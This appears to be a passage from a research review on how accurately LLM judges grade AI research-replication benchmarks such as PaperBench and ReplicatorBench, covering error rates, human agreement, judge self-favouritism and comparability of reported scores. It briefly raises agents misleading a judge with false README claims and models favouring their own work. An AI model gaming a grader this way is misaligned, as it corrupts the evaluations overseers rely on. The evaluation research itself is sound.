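On JudgeEval, o1's precision, recall and accuracy are all 0.84. JudgeEval does not report *s* and *t* directly, but if about half the leaves are met, values of about 0.84 for both would produce these figures. If we use 0.84 for illustration, a submission that meets none of the leaves gets 16%, and each point it deserves adds only 0.68 points to its score.

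| Deserved score | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.0% |
| 10% | 22.8% |
| 30% | 36.4% |
| 50% | 50.0% |
| 70% | 63.6% |
| 90% | 77.2% |
| 100% | 84.0% |

The judge tends to score poor submissions too high because they contain many leaves it can wrongly pass and few it can wrongly fail. It tends to score good submissions too low for the opposite reason. These errors also shrink the differences between agents. If one agent deserves 30% and another deserves 50%, the expected gap between their judged scores is 13.6 points instead of 20. The gap would be only 8.8 points with *s* = *t* = 0.72, which is roughly what o3-mini's F1 on Code Development leaves would imply. On average, the better agent still scores higher.

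Grading more leaves reduces the random scatter around the expected score but does not remove this distortion. With equally weighted leaves and independent errors, the standard deviation of a submission's score would be about 1.8 percentage points for a rubric with 416 leaves, compared with 4.4 for one with 69. The actual scatter is probably larger because the weights are uneven and errors tend to come in groups.

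PaperBench's results show that *s* and *t* are not constant. Starace and colleagues report an average of 2.6% for o3-mini with the BasicAgent scaffold, which the formula would turn into an impossible deserved score of about −20%. If *s* and *t* were known and constant, a score could be corrected by solving the formula for *p*, as epidemiologists do when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

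The same result means that the judge wrongly passed at most 2.6% of the rubric by weight, even if o3-mini's submissions deserved no credit. That is far below the 16% in the illustration. Individual runs also suggest a rate below 16%. Of o3-mini's 60 runs, 14 scored 0.0%, including two of the three on *Robust CLIP*, whose rubric has 70 Code Development leaves. A judge that wrongly passed each of those leaves 16% of the time would fail all 70 about once in 200,000 attempts.

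False passes must therefore be much rarer on nearly empty submissions than the illustration assumes. This is expected, because the judge has nothing to mistake for a correct implementation when there is no code for a requirement, and every Execution and Result Match leaf fails automatically without a reproduce.sh script. A half-finished replication is harder to grade because it contains code that looks like what the paper describes but differs in some detail.

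False passes also seem to have been rare on results. The submissions that o1 produced with the IterativeAgent scaffold contained much plausible code but earned little Execution credit and no Result Match credit. Many of these leaves were probably easy to fail, because the scripts had produced few results. The published scores don't rule out frequent false passes on Code Development. If *s* = *t* = 0.72, the 43.3% that o1 earned there would correspond to a deserved score of 34.8%.

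Error rates that vary by submission can also exaggerate the differences between agents' scores. Suppose the judge misgrades 2% of leaves in nearly empty submissions and 16% of both met and unmet leaves in substantial ones. An agent that deserves 0% would then get 2%, and one that deserves 30% would get 36.4%, widening the gap from 30 points to 34.4. The same judge could exaggerate the difference between a weak agent and a capable one while understating the difference between two capable ones.

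### Grading whole branches at once

Starace and colleagues also tried a cheaper way of judging, called pruning. They cut the rubric tree at a chosen depth and merged everything below each cut into one long criterion. The judge then scored each merged criterion from 0 to 1 by how much of it the submission had met. Cutting at depth 3 reduced the cost of grading to a tenth, which would bring the average with o3-mini down to about $7 per paper.

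*PaperBench* reports the result of pruning the rubric for one JudgeEval submission, a partial replication of *RICE*, which was graded three times at each depth. At depth 3, the overall score was already close to the score from the full rubric. The paper describes the loss of accuracy as slight but calls the result preliminary, and it mentions other cases in which the judge did badly with a pruned rubric.

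One submission is very little evidence for the pruned judge. The test compared total scores, and a total can be right even when the individual judgements are wrong, if the errors cancel out. A judge that gave every submission the same middling score would look accurate when tested on one submission that deserved that score. A better test would use many submissions of varying quality and check whether the pruned judge ranks them correctly.

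Pruning also gives up some of the rubric's benefits, since a researcher can no longer see which requirement cost the submission its credit.

### What the test leaves out

Starace and colleagues acknowledge that their judge is less accurate than a human expert. JudgeEval could not have shown otherwise, because it treats the human grades as correct, which gives the expert a perfect score. The paper does not report having two people grade the same submission independently, so o3-mini's F1 of 0.83 is hard to interpret. That score would be close to the practical limit if a second expert scored 0.85 against the first, but well below it if the second expert scored 0.98.

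*Idea2Plan* (2025), which tests how well language models write research plans, fills this gap by measuring human agreement in its own version of JudgeEval. Two people independently graded one plan for each of 30 papers. They agreed on 88.4% of the yes-or-no questions, and a third person settled the rest. Because each of those decisions went against one of the two graders, they matched the final labels on about 94% of questions on average. GPT-5 reached an F1 of 0.937 against the same labels. F1 and percentage agreement are different measures, but this suggests that GPT-5 was about as close to the final labels as a single human grader. All the models tested wrongly passed more criteria than they wrongly failed. Research plans are short, however, and a judge that grades them well may still struggle with a repository of unfamiliar code.

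JudgeEval's submissions may also differ from what agents produce. Starace and colleagues do not mention including any written by agents. An altered version of the authors' own codebase will tend to keep the paper's names and structure, which may make it easier to check. An agent has to invent its own structure, and it may write a function with the right name that does something simpler than the paper requires. Strong agents' work is also harder to judge because their codebases are longer, so the ten-file limit matters more, and their mistakes are likely to be subtler than those in a replication from early 2025.

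None of the submissions in JudgeEval was an attempt to mislead the judge. The judge sees the agent's README for every type of leaf, so a confident but false description of the code there could influence any verdict. Starace and colleagues suggest testing judges on adversarial submissions but did not do so. They also used o3-mini to grade submissions from an agent running on o3-mini, and JudgeEval does not test whether a model favours its own work. The main results show no obvious sign of such favouritism, since o3-mini got the lowest average score of the six models.

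JudgeEval measures how well the judge agrees with people, but it also doesn't test whether the judge gives the same grades each time. Starace and colleagues note that their judge is not deterministic, so it can give different answers to the same prompt. *Into the Unknown* describes a test of repeatability with judges from 2026. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each graded the same 52 submissions four times, working as agents inside their companies' coding tools, Codex and Claude Code. The researchers measured how often all four gradings matched, for the whole submission and for each node of the rubric. The ratings include "unresolved" and "not applicable", whereas SimpleJudge can only give 0 or 1.

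Repeatability matters more for *Into the Unknown* than for PaperBench. A submission in *Into the Unknown* passes only if every relevant node passes, so one changed verdict can reverse the outcome. In PaperBench, one changed verdict on an average leaf moves the score by about a quarter of a percentage point. A judge can give the same wrong verdict every time, so a repeatability test can only supplement a comparison with human grading.

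### Newer judges

The models in JudgeEval's published results date from 2024 and early 2025, and benchmark users have since switched to stronger ones. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) graded their agents' PaperBench submissions with GPT-5.4. Grading all 20 papers cost about $832, or $42 per paper, which is less than the 2025 estimate for o3-mini. They still say the cost seriously limited how often they could repeat the evaluation.

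GPT-5.4 is very likely a better judge than o3-mini, but the F1 of 0.83 was measured for o3-mini, so it does not show how much better. Switching to a more accurate judge can also change an agent's score when the agent's work has not changed. In the illustration with *s* = *t* = 0.84, a submission that deserves 25% gets 33%, so switching to a perfect judge could look like an 8-point drop in the agent's ability. If the old judge was too strict, for example because it missed code outside the ten files it saw, the agent would instead seem to have improved.

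PaperBench's code is public in OpenAI's Frontier Evals, a repository of tests for advanced models, so other researchers can run it with a judge model of their choice. In December 2025, the Inspect Evals reimplementation of PaperBench still used SimpleJudge, with the same steps of ranking files and then grading each criterion. It accepts only OpenAI models as judges because of how it counts tokens. Its documentation advises using the same judge model for all agents in a comparison. To compare a 2026 agent with the 2025 results, a researcher would therefore have to grade the new submissions with o3-mini or regrade the old ones with the newer judge.

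## How far human graders agree with each other and with model judges

Starace and colleagues give no figure for agreement between human graders. *ReplicatorBench* does, for replications in social and behavioural science rather than machine learning. Three other recent benchmarks provide evidence about agreement, but they grade research reports, single steps in ongoing research projects, and military planning documents, so their figures may not carry over to replication.

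### Three people per checkpoint

The 39 claims in *ReplicatorBench* come from SCORE, a US defence research programme in which teams of researchers retested published findings on new data. Each team fixed its analysis plan and its standard for success in advance, and 20 of the claims met the standard. The agents follow the same process, in which they extract the details of the original study, search the web for suitable new data, plan and run an analysis, and decide whether the claim holds up. The benchmark supplies the data for the later steps, so a failed search does not spoil them.

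The benchmark has 3,128 checkpoints, which correspond to PaperBench's leaves. For most of them, the judge (GPT-4o) compares the agent's work with a human-written reference, such as the team's plan or final report, and grades it from 0 to 3. The ten execution checkpoints for each claim have no human reference, so the judge reads the logs and gives a 0 or a 1.

The researchers tested the judge on extraction separately. People graded 53 extracted items from six papers, with three grades per item, and the judge's grades had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with theirs (1 would mean an identical ranking). Extraction is probably the easiest stage to judge, because it only requires comparing short pieces of text. ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap that takes little compute, reached 0.75.

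Three people with research experience graded each of 128 checkpoints from the design, execution and interpretation stages. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.591, which the paper describes as moderate. The Pearson correlation with the human grades was 0.659 for GPT-4o and 0.525 for GPT-5. The paper reports these figures only for the three stages combined, so they would not show whether GPT-4o is much better at checking a log than at assessing a research plan.

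People also disagreed when they did the extraction themselves. Three annotators filled in the extraction form for every paper, and the judge graded each one's answers against the other two's. The annotators averaged 71 out of 100. The best agent, running on GPT-5, scored 64, about 90% of the annotators' average.

No judge is needed to check whether the agent reached the same conclusion as the human team. The agent running on GPT-5-mini did so for 49% of the claims, no better than guessing, yet the judge gave its interpretations an average of 87 out of 100. Even if every interpretation with the right conclusion scored 100, the others must have averaged about 75. Good agreement with human graders on individual checkpoints would not fix this, because the conclusion counts for too little in the score.

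### Whether GPT-4o favoured its own work

GPT-4o was the original judge, and one of the agents also ran on it, so the researchers regraded everything with GPT-5 to check whether GPT-4o had inflated that agent's scores. Each cell below gives GPT-4o's score first and GPT-5's second.

| Agent's model | Extraction | Design | Execution | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 61.0 / 60.3 | 83.8 / 54.2 | 95.2 / 88.4 | 94.5 / 72.1 |
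| GPT-4o | 57.6 / 55.9 | 77.5 / 48.8 | 80.5 / 71.5 | 82.3 / 53.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 62.9 / 59.7 | 69.2 / 42.7 | 69.1 / 64.4 | 87.0 / 73.6 |
| GPT-5 | 63.7 / 58.9 | 79.4 / 54.0 | 95.1 / 94.3 | 91.3 / 77.4 |

GPT-4o never ranked its own agent higher than third out of four, and GPT-5 gave that agent the same rank at every stage, which rules out strong favouritism by GPT-4o. Milder favouritism could still have raised the agent's score without changing its rank. Switching the judge from GPT-4o to GPT-5 lowered the GPT-4o agent's interpretation score by 29 points and the other agents' scores by 13 to 22. Mild favouritism by GPT-4o could explain the larger drop, but GPT-5 may instead have been generous to its own agent, which it ranked first for execution and interpretation, or it may simply grade weak interpretations more harshly. On extraction, however, GPT-5's own agent lost the most points in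 the switch.

*ReplicatorBench* keeps GPT-4o as its main judge because its grades correlate more closely with human grades. That is reasonable, but it does not rule out favouritism, since a judge can grade one agent somewhat too generously and still correlate well overall. A better test would compare each judge's grades with the human grades separately for its own agent and for the others.

Absolute scores also depend on the judge. In the table, design scores for all four agents fell by 25 to 30 points when GPT-5 did the grading.

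### What counts as matching an expert

GPT-4o's 0.659 is a Pearson correlation and the graders' 0.591 is an alpha, so the higher number does not show that the judge is better than people. Alpha falls when one grader is consistently stricter than another, while a Pearson correlation ignores such differences. The paper also does not specify whether the judge's grades were compared with individual graders or with the average of all three, which affects how the two figures compare.

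A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the three graders share an underlying view of each checkpoint and differ from it only by independent noise. Treat alpha as the reliability *r* of one grader, meaning the share of the variation in that person's grades that reflects the shared view. Then

correlation of one grader with the shared view = √*r* = √0.591 ≈ 0.77

reliability of the average of three graders = 3*r* / (1 + 2*r*) ≈ 0.81

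correlation of that average with the shared view ≈ √0.81 ≈ 0.90

A fourth grader of the same quality would therefore correlate with the other three graders' average at about 0.77 × 0.90 ≈ 0.69. If the paper compared the models with that average, GPT-5 did clearly worse than a typical human grader and GPT-4o did slightly worse, although 128 checkpoints are too few to be sure of such a small difference. If the paper compared them with individual graders, the matching human correlation is about 0.59, and GPT-4o did slightly better than that.

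The same problem arises in *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), which uses human agreement to decide which model judges to admit. The benchmark covers military planning, not replication. Models read a packet of documents about a fictional crisis and write a brief, which a judge grades against pass/fail requirements written by experts. The researchers had four qualified planners grade the same 190 verdicts. They admit a judge only if its kappa with the planners' majority verdict at least matches the planners' average kappa with one another, and its F1 at finding failed requirements is at least 0.80.

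GPT-5.6 passed, with a kappa of 0.54 against the experts' 0.43 and an F1 of 0.82. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 did not. But the 0.54 measures agreement with the experts' majority verdict, which is less noisy than any one expert's, and it excludes the 26 verdicts on which the experts split two against two. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also report fairer comparisons, in which the judge scores slightly lower than the experts.

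| Comparison (kappa) | GPT-5.6 | Planners |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with individual planners | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Agreement with the majority of three planners, leaving out the fourth | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Agreement between pairs of planners ranged from 0.30 to 0.60, a wider spread than these gaps, so it is fair to say that GPT-5.6 grades like another planner, but not that it grades better than one. The researchers also used the same expert verdicts to choose the judge's prompt, which probably raised its measured agreement with the experts a little.

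*JHealthBench-L* (2026), which grades medical answers in Japanese, illustrates the problem with such rules. Two physicians agreed with each other at an F1 of 0.756, which the benchmark uses as its reference line for judges. The same physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898 against the final gold labels, which were settled by adjudication. A judge that scored 0.80 against those labels would exceed the reference line but be less accurate than either physician.

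This kind of rule also becomes easier to pass as the experts disagree more. The second condition in *MA-Bench* is meant to set a fixed minimum, but it is weak on its own. The experts' majority failed 66% of the requirements, so a judge that failed all of them would have an F1 of 0.79, just under the threshold. Its kappa would be 0, however, so the two conditions work much better together than separately.

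### Easy and hard items

Disagreement among people can also hide a judge's mistakes. When two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, any third answer agrees with one of them, even if it is random. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) showed this with existing data in which five people had labelled whether one sentence implied another. On one dataset, the alpha among the people was 0.70 and the alpha between Claude 3 Sonnet and their majority verdict was 0.72, so the model appeared at least as good as a person.

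They then split the data by how much the human graders agreed. On the most contested pairs, the human alpha was 0.04 and the model's was 0.37. On the 58% of pairs where all five people gave the same answer, the model's alpha was 0.83, and it disagreed with them 11% of the time. The comparison with people is not quite fair here, because the human alpha for those pairs is 1 by definition. But an 11% error rate on questions that nobody found difficult is a real weakness, and it was not visible in the overall figure.

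Separating contested cases from clear ones would also be informative for replication. Experts disagree with each other about whether an implementation is close enough to the paper, so a judge that differs from one expert on that question is less concerning than a judge that misses a function three people found easily. Falck and colleagues report that their replication judge agrees with human assessments, and that claim is also easier to interpret with the two kinds of cases separated.

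### Swapping one judge for another

Without human grades, researchers can still check whether their results depend on the choice of judge. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) did this for tasks that are each one step in a researcher's real project, such as repairing a training script or revising a paper, rather than a replication. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash graded the same work on a subset of the tasks, giving 9,874 pairs of verdicts.

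| | Qwen passes | Qwen fails |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek passes | 8,043 | 67 |
| DeepSeek fails | 648 | 1,116 |

DeepSeek and Qwen agreed on 92.8% of the verdicts, with a kappa of 0.717. When they disagreed, DeepSeek was usually stricter. It failed 648 items that Qwen passed, and passed only 67 that Qwen failed. Overall, DeepSeek passed 82% of the items and Qwen passed 88%.

The disagreements are systematic, so averaging does not remove most of them, and every agent tends to score higher under Qwen. The ranking barely changes because most of the shift affects all agents. On the 20 tasks that Lin and colleagues used to compare rankings, the two judges' orderings of seven models had a Spearman correlation of 0.964, equivalent to one pair of adjacent models swapping places. Rankings were somewhat less stable when a task counted only if every item passed, with an average correlation across three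 judges of 0.903 instead of 0.952.

A six-point shift matters most when a score is compared with a fixed threshold or a human baseline. The experiment cannot show whether DeepSeek is too strict or Qwen too lenient. Lin and colleagues say their next step is independent human grading.

Agreement among model judges is not a substitute for agreement with human graders. In *MA-Bench*, judges from three companies agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.61 to 0.70, compared with 0.43 among the human planners, so the models share some grading habits that the planners do not. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that how closely model-human agreement approaches agreement among people depends on what is being graded. With the same five judges and three people, model-human agreement reached 88% of the human level on factual questions about culture, but only 58% and 66% on two more subjective rubrics.

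### Pass, fail or something in between

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that model judges agreed more closely with human experts when grades had two levels instead of three. The study used long reports that AI systems wrote in answer to research questions, a task that involves no replication. Nine experts and three model judges graded the reports against 2,593 criteria, using "satisfied", "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied". The macro F1 between judges and experts was 0.53 to 0.57 with all three grades, and 0.72 to 0.76 when "partially satisfied" was counted as "not satisfied".

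Part of this gain of about 20 points arises because random guessing scores higher when there are fewer grades. A judge that guesses at random gets a macro F1 of about 0.5 with two equally common grades, but only about 0.33 with three. The judges covered roughly 46% of the distance from guessing to perfect agreement with two grades and 32% with three, which is still a clear drop. Macro F1 also penalizes a disagreement between "satisfied" and "partially satisfied" as much as one between "satisfied" and "not satisfied", though the first changes the attempt's score by only half as much.

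*Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which grades whether chatbots give up correct positions under pressure, found that its judge and people disagreed mostly about the middle grade. People also have trouble with this grade, because "partially" can mean that most of the work is there, that a start has been made, or that the grader is unsure.

This is a good reason to give partial credit by adding criteria rather than grades. If a replication should get some credit for implementing a method without its final step, the rubric can have one leaf for the main method and another for the final step. Graders then answer two clearer questions, and a reader can see which part was missing. PaperBench's leaves already work this way, but its cheaper pruned judge scores whole branches from 0 to 1, which brings back vague intermediate grades. Splitting doesn't remove every borderline case, because someone still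 has to decide what the first leaf requires, and a submission can fall just short of that too.

### A ceiling or a fault in the criteria

Moderate agreement among experts can be understood in two ways, and they lead to different advice.

On the first view, disagreement among human graders is inherent in the task. If competent, careful readers still disagree, a judge cannot agree with all of them and should not be held to a higher standard than another expert. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) takes this view of a large medical benchmark on which GPT-4.1 reached an F1 of 0.709 against physicians. It attributes this score mainly to disagreement among the physicians, which occurred in about 22.5% of cases, and estimates that better prompts would remove only a small part of the disagreement.

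Model judges do not always agree with human graders as closely as the graders agree with each other. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), two people grading Brazilian university entrance exams had a kappa of 0.82 with each other, while the judge had 0.69 with one and 0.64 with the other. Most of that gap must come from the judge rather than from disagreement between the graders.

A model judge could match the average human grade more closely than another person would. In the calculation for *ReplicatorBench*, a fourth person would correlate with the average grade at 0.69, but a judge that captured the graders' shared view perfectly would reach 0.90. The level of agreement among people is still a sensible standard for deciding whether a judge can replace a person.

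On the second view, disagreement is a sign that the criteria do not define good work precisely. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes criteria with unclear boundaries, categories that overlap, and cases where several answers are legitimate. Clearer wording helps with unclear boundaries, but it cannot remove a real difference of opinion about how closely a replication has to follow the original.

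There is good evidence that the wording of criteria affects agreement. Sharma and colleagues found that adding short examples to their criteria raised the F1 between judges and experts by 1 to 3 points, while having a language model rewrite and expand the criteria lowered it by about 20 points. In *MA-Bench*, agreement was worst on criteria that describe a mistake, where a "pass" means that the mistake is present. In their notes, the planners blame this confusing convention. The researchers found 13 such criteria worded the wrong way round, and a judge that agreed with the planners on those would have repeated their confusion.

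Forcing graders to choose one answer creates another kind of disagreement, because two people may both find "yes" and "no" defensible and then pick differently. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting graders mark every answer they consider reasonable. In the paper's experiment on toxic comments, the judge chosen by the usual method performed 34% worse than the judge chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers.

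Researchers have to look at individual criteria to find out which explanation applies. Rair and colleagues count only cases where at least one grader thought a criterion was met. Graders easily agree that something is absent, so including the other cases can make a rarely met criterion look far more reliable than it is. In Rair and colleagues' study of commercial documents, the disagreement was concentrated in a few criteria, which could then be rewritten.

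The published alpha for *ReplicatorBench* doesn't show which explanation is right, because it pools 128 checkpoints from three different stages. If the graders mostly disagreed about whether code had run, the criteria need work, but if they mostly disagreed about whether a research plan was sound, 0.591 may be close to what experts can achieve. PaperBench's narrower leaves probably reduce both kinds of disagreement, but a narrow criterion can also be uninformative. For example, two people would agree almost perfectly on whether a submission contains a README file, which has very little to do with whether the paper's results hold up.

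## Why reported PaperBench scores range from 30% to 93%

PaperBench scores depend on more than the judge. Chen and colleagues reported 29.45% for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on GPT-5.5, and up to 33.73% for their own system, AiScientist. In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team listed scores of 93.0% for its new model, Qwen3.8-Max, and 90.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Qwen's results table labels these scores "PaperBench", but according to a note below the table, they come from Code-Dev, in which nobody runs the code. The two reports also differ in almost every other part of the setup.

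| | Chen and colleagues | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Variant | Full benchmark | Code-Dev |
| Judge | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Scaffold | Codex or AiScientist | BasicAgent |
| Time limit | 24 hours | 12 hours |
| GPU | One Nvidia H20 | Not stated |
| Runs | Not stated | 3 |

### What Code-Dev leaves out

Code-Dev grades only the Code Development leaves, so the agent needs no GPU and its experiments don't have to finish running. Starace and colleagues created this variant for researchers who cannot afford the full benchmark, and they describe it as a less robust test. Code-Dev cuts grading costs by about 85% when o3-mini is the judge.

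That saving matters more now than it did in 2025, because grading a submission can now cost more than producing it. In 2025, one attempt by o1 cost about $400, six times as much as grading it. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, an attempt cost $12 with the best version of AiScientist and $33 with Codex, while grading cost about $42.

The choice of benchmark variant alone changed o1's score by 19 points. With the IterativeAgent scaffold, o1 scored 24.4% on the full benchmark and 43.4% on Code-Dev. It had earned 43.3% of the Code Development credit in the full benchmark, so its code was about equally good in both. Its Code-Dev score was higher because that variant excludes the rubric leaves on which o1 earned almost nothing.

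Starace and colleagues call the relationship between the two scores weak. For o1, the correlation was 0.48, which means that Code-Dev scores explain only about 23% of the variation in full scores. The line that best fits o1's results is

full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 0.05

For a Code-Dev score of 93%, this formula gives a full score of about 47%. That is a poor prediction for Qwen3.8-Max because the formula describes a model that could rarely get its experiments to run.

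Code Development credit was a much better guide to the average scores of different agents in 2025. Across the nine combinations of model and scaffold that Starace and colleagues tested with a 12-hour limit, its correlation with the full score was about 0.99, partly because it is a component of that score and those agents earned hardly any other credit. Among agents that get most of the code right, differences in the full score will come mainly from the rubric leaves that Code-Dev omits.

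The weights also limit what can be inferred about full-benchmark performance from a Code-Dev score. Code Development leaves seem to carry between half and two-thirds of the weight in a typical rubric. With half the weight there, an agent that earned 93% of the Code Development credit would score 46.5% on the full benchmark if it earned nothing else, and 96.5% if it passed all the other leaves. With two-thirds, the range is 62% to 95%. An agent that scores 93.0% on Code-Dev might therefore replicate most of the papers' results or none of them.

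### What the other differences explain

The choice of variant does not explain the whole gap. Even if all of Codex's 29.45% came from Code Development leaves, it would have earned only 44% to 59% of the available Code Development credit, depending on how much weight those leaves carry. Any credit for running code or matching results would lower that share. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.5% on the same type of leaf in Qwen's test, so at least 30 percentage points remain unexplained.

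Better models probably explain some of the range. In Qwen's test, Qwen3.7-Max scored 64.8%, 28 points less than its successor with the same judge and scaffold. *ReproAgent* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect on Code-Dev, where its own scaffold scored 39.7% with Gemini 3 Flash and 73.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The choice of judge could also account for many points of the difference. In *ReplicatorBench*, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the judge lowered the scores for research plans by 25 to 30 points. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Qwen reports how well their judge agrees with human graders on PaperBench, and neither regraded its submissions with the other's judge.

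On average, a judge can award 93% only if it passes at least 93% of the leaves that the submissions really meet. Qwen's judge, Claude Opus 4.6, must therefore be either more accurate or more lenient than the 2025 judge. The following table shows how leniency would affect scores, assuming that the judge passes 98% of the leaves that a submission meets.

| Share of unmet leaves the judge wrongly passes | Deserved score behind a reported 93.0% | Deserved score behind a reported 64.8% |
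|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 62% |
| 30% | 93% | 51% |
| 50% | 90% | 31% |

Even if the judge wrongly passed half of the unmet leaves, a careful reader of the code would still give Qwen3.8-Max about 90%, because its submission has few unmet leaves. The same reader would give Qwen3.7-Max only 31%. Moderate leniency could therefore greatly inflate middling scores, but only extreme leniency could produce a 93% from poor code. Running the code could also reveal mistakes that a careful reader would miss.

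Claude Opus 4.6 gave 80.3% to Opus 4.8 and 88.8% to Fable 5, which are also Anthropic models. It gave higher scores to GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8-Max, so it shows no obvious bias towards its own company's models.

The scaffold and the time limit should both have favoured Chen and colleagues. BasicAgent is simple, whereas AiScientist has a coordinating agent that delegates to specialists for reading the paper, planning, writing code and running experiments. The specialists record their plans, decisions and failures in shared files for later specialists to build on. On the full benchmark with the open-weight model GLM-5, AiScientist scored 33.73% and BasicAgent 22.58%. Removing the shared files lowered AiScientist's score by 6.41 points.

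Chen and colleagues also allowed twice as much time as Qwen did. In 2025, going from 12 to 36 hours raised o1's score by only 1.6 points, but extra time may help newer agents that can use it. Agents on Code-Dev can also spend all their time on the code, because they don't have to run experiments as agents on the full benchmark do.

Hardware hardly matters for Code-Dev, since the judge gives no credit for running the code. On the full benchmark, it affects which experiments can finish. The H20 GPU used by Chen and colleagues has four times as much memory as the A10 used by Starace and colleagues, so Chen and colleagues' results are not strictly comparable with the 2025 results either.

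The number of runs cannot explain a gap of 60 points, but it matters for small gaps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average over three runs in 2025 had a standard error of 0.8 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points for a single run. If AiScientist and Codex vary as much and each ran once, their scores would typically differ by about 2 points even if the systems were equally good. AiScientist's lead of 4.28 points is about twice that, and it was ahead on 14 of the 20 papers, so the lead is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

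Models may also have been trained on the original code, which is online for almost all of the papers. Starace and colleagues warned that future models might memorise it. They thought this unlikely for the models of early 2025 because the papers were so recent, but it is much more likely for the models of 2026. Memorised code would raise Code Development credit most directly, and the list of forbidden websites does not prevent memorisation. Qwen's note on PaperBench does not mention that list, although for another coding benchmark Qwen blocked commands that could download the target repository.

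### Scores from both variants in one table

Published comparisons sometimes mix Code-Dev scores with scores on the full benchmark. Hu and colleagues compare ReproAgent's Code-Dev scores with those of other systems and present all of them as Code-Dev results. With Gemini 3 Flash, they report 39.7% for ReproAgent and 30.5% for AiScientist. But AiScientist's score on each of the 20 papers matches the one Chen and colleagues report for the full benchmark.

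The older results have the same problem. Hu and colleagues' main table gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet with BasicAgent an average of 19.8%, and its scores on individual papers match the full-benchmark scores in *PaperBench*. The right comparison is Claude's 35.4% on Code Development leaves, reported in an appendix to *ReproAgent*. Using that score reduces ReproAgent's lead from 54 points to 38, and some of the remaining lead is due to its newer model.

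ReproAgent's 9-point lead over AiScientist may not exist. If all of AiScientist's 30.5% came from Code Development leaves, it earned between 46% and 61% of the credit for those leaves, more than ReproAgent's 39.7%. If a lot of it came from running code, ReproAgent could still be ahead on Code Development. Chen and colleagues do not break their scores down by leaf type, so the published figures don't show which system is ahead.

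Hu and colleagues' experiments with parts of their own system removed do not have this problem, because all the scores come from Code-Dev. The system, ReproAgent, extracts a list of requirements from the paper and looks for useful code in related repositories. Its average score with Gemini 3 Flash fell by 14.1 points without the list and by 18.1 without the related code. A scaffold can therefore make a large difference on Code-Dev too, at least with a weaker model.

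### What a judge can learn by reading code

Code-Dev uses only the type of leaf that PaperBench's original judge graded least accurately, with an F1 of 0.72. Newer judges are probably more accurate, but some of the difficulty comes from not running the code.

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) studied this on a simpler task, fixing reported problems in existing Python projects. The study used 7,291 patches (sets of code changes) from 15 coding systems, and the projects' tests had already shown which patches worked. For each problem, a model explored the repository and wrote a rubric, typically with about ten weighted criteria. GPT-5.4, which Chen and colleagues also used as their judge, then graded each patch by reading it.

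Better work generally got higher scores. When one patch for a problem passed the tests and another failed, the passing patch scored higher about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ranking the 15 systems by the scores of their failing patches alone gave almost the same order as ranking them by how many problems they solved, with a Spearman correlation of 0.968.

Scores for individual patches were much less reliable. About 18% of the failing patches scored at least as high as the average passing patch. One patch scored 0.943 even though it added a stray fragment of code that prevented Python from loading the file. The fragment was in the text the judge received, and an ordinary syntax checker would have found it.

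In another case, the problem called for a one-line change to the default permissions for uploaded files. Four patches made only this change. Three of them scored 0.76 and the fourth scored 0.24, because the judge failed it on four criteria that all depended on the same line. Eight more patches made the same effective change alongside other edits, and the judge failed six of them on those four criteria.

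A single misreading can therefore make a submission fail several criteria. When this judge graded the same patches five times, its scores had an average standard deviation of only 0.02, so a standard repeatability test might not have raised concerns about it.

Reading the code can also reveal problems that tests miss. One patch passed all its tests but broke a related feature that none of them covered. The rubric had a criterion for that feature, and the judge correctly marked it as unmet. Hu and colleagues describe a similar problem in replication, where generated code runs and produces plausible results but replaces the paper's algorithm with a generic one. Running such code would not reveal the problem, but comparing it with the paper could.

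Models still miss many differences between papers and code. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collected 92 real examples from reports by people who had used or reproduced published code. In one, the code restricted two quantities to values between 0 and 1, which the paper did not mention. *SciCoQA* tested 22 models by giving them the papers and code and asking them to list the discrepancies. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 46.7% of the known ones.

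Grading a leaf should be easier than this, because the leaf specifies which detail to check. But a rubric does not cover every detail that affects a result, and a mistake that none of Code-Dev's leaves covers cannot lower the score. On the full benchmark, it might still cause a crash or a wrong result.

A judge that reads the code can establish with some confidence that a submission contains the paper's method, baselines and correct settings, and can sometimes find a mistake that would not show up in the results. It cannot establish that the parts work together, that training succeeds or that the results support the paper's claims. A Code-Dev score of 93% is good evidence that a model can turn a paper into a plausible and nearly complete implementation, but it is not evidence that the model replicated the experiments.

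### Subsets and newer benchmarks

Some published scores do not cover all 20 papers. OpenAI's score for GPT-5.2, for example, covers only ten. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Codex averaged 43.2% on its ten best papers and 15.7% on its ten worst, so the same work could score anywhere in that range depending on which ten were counted. A score on a subset is therefore comparable only with other scores on the same papers.

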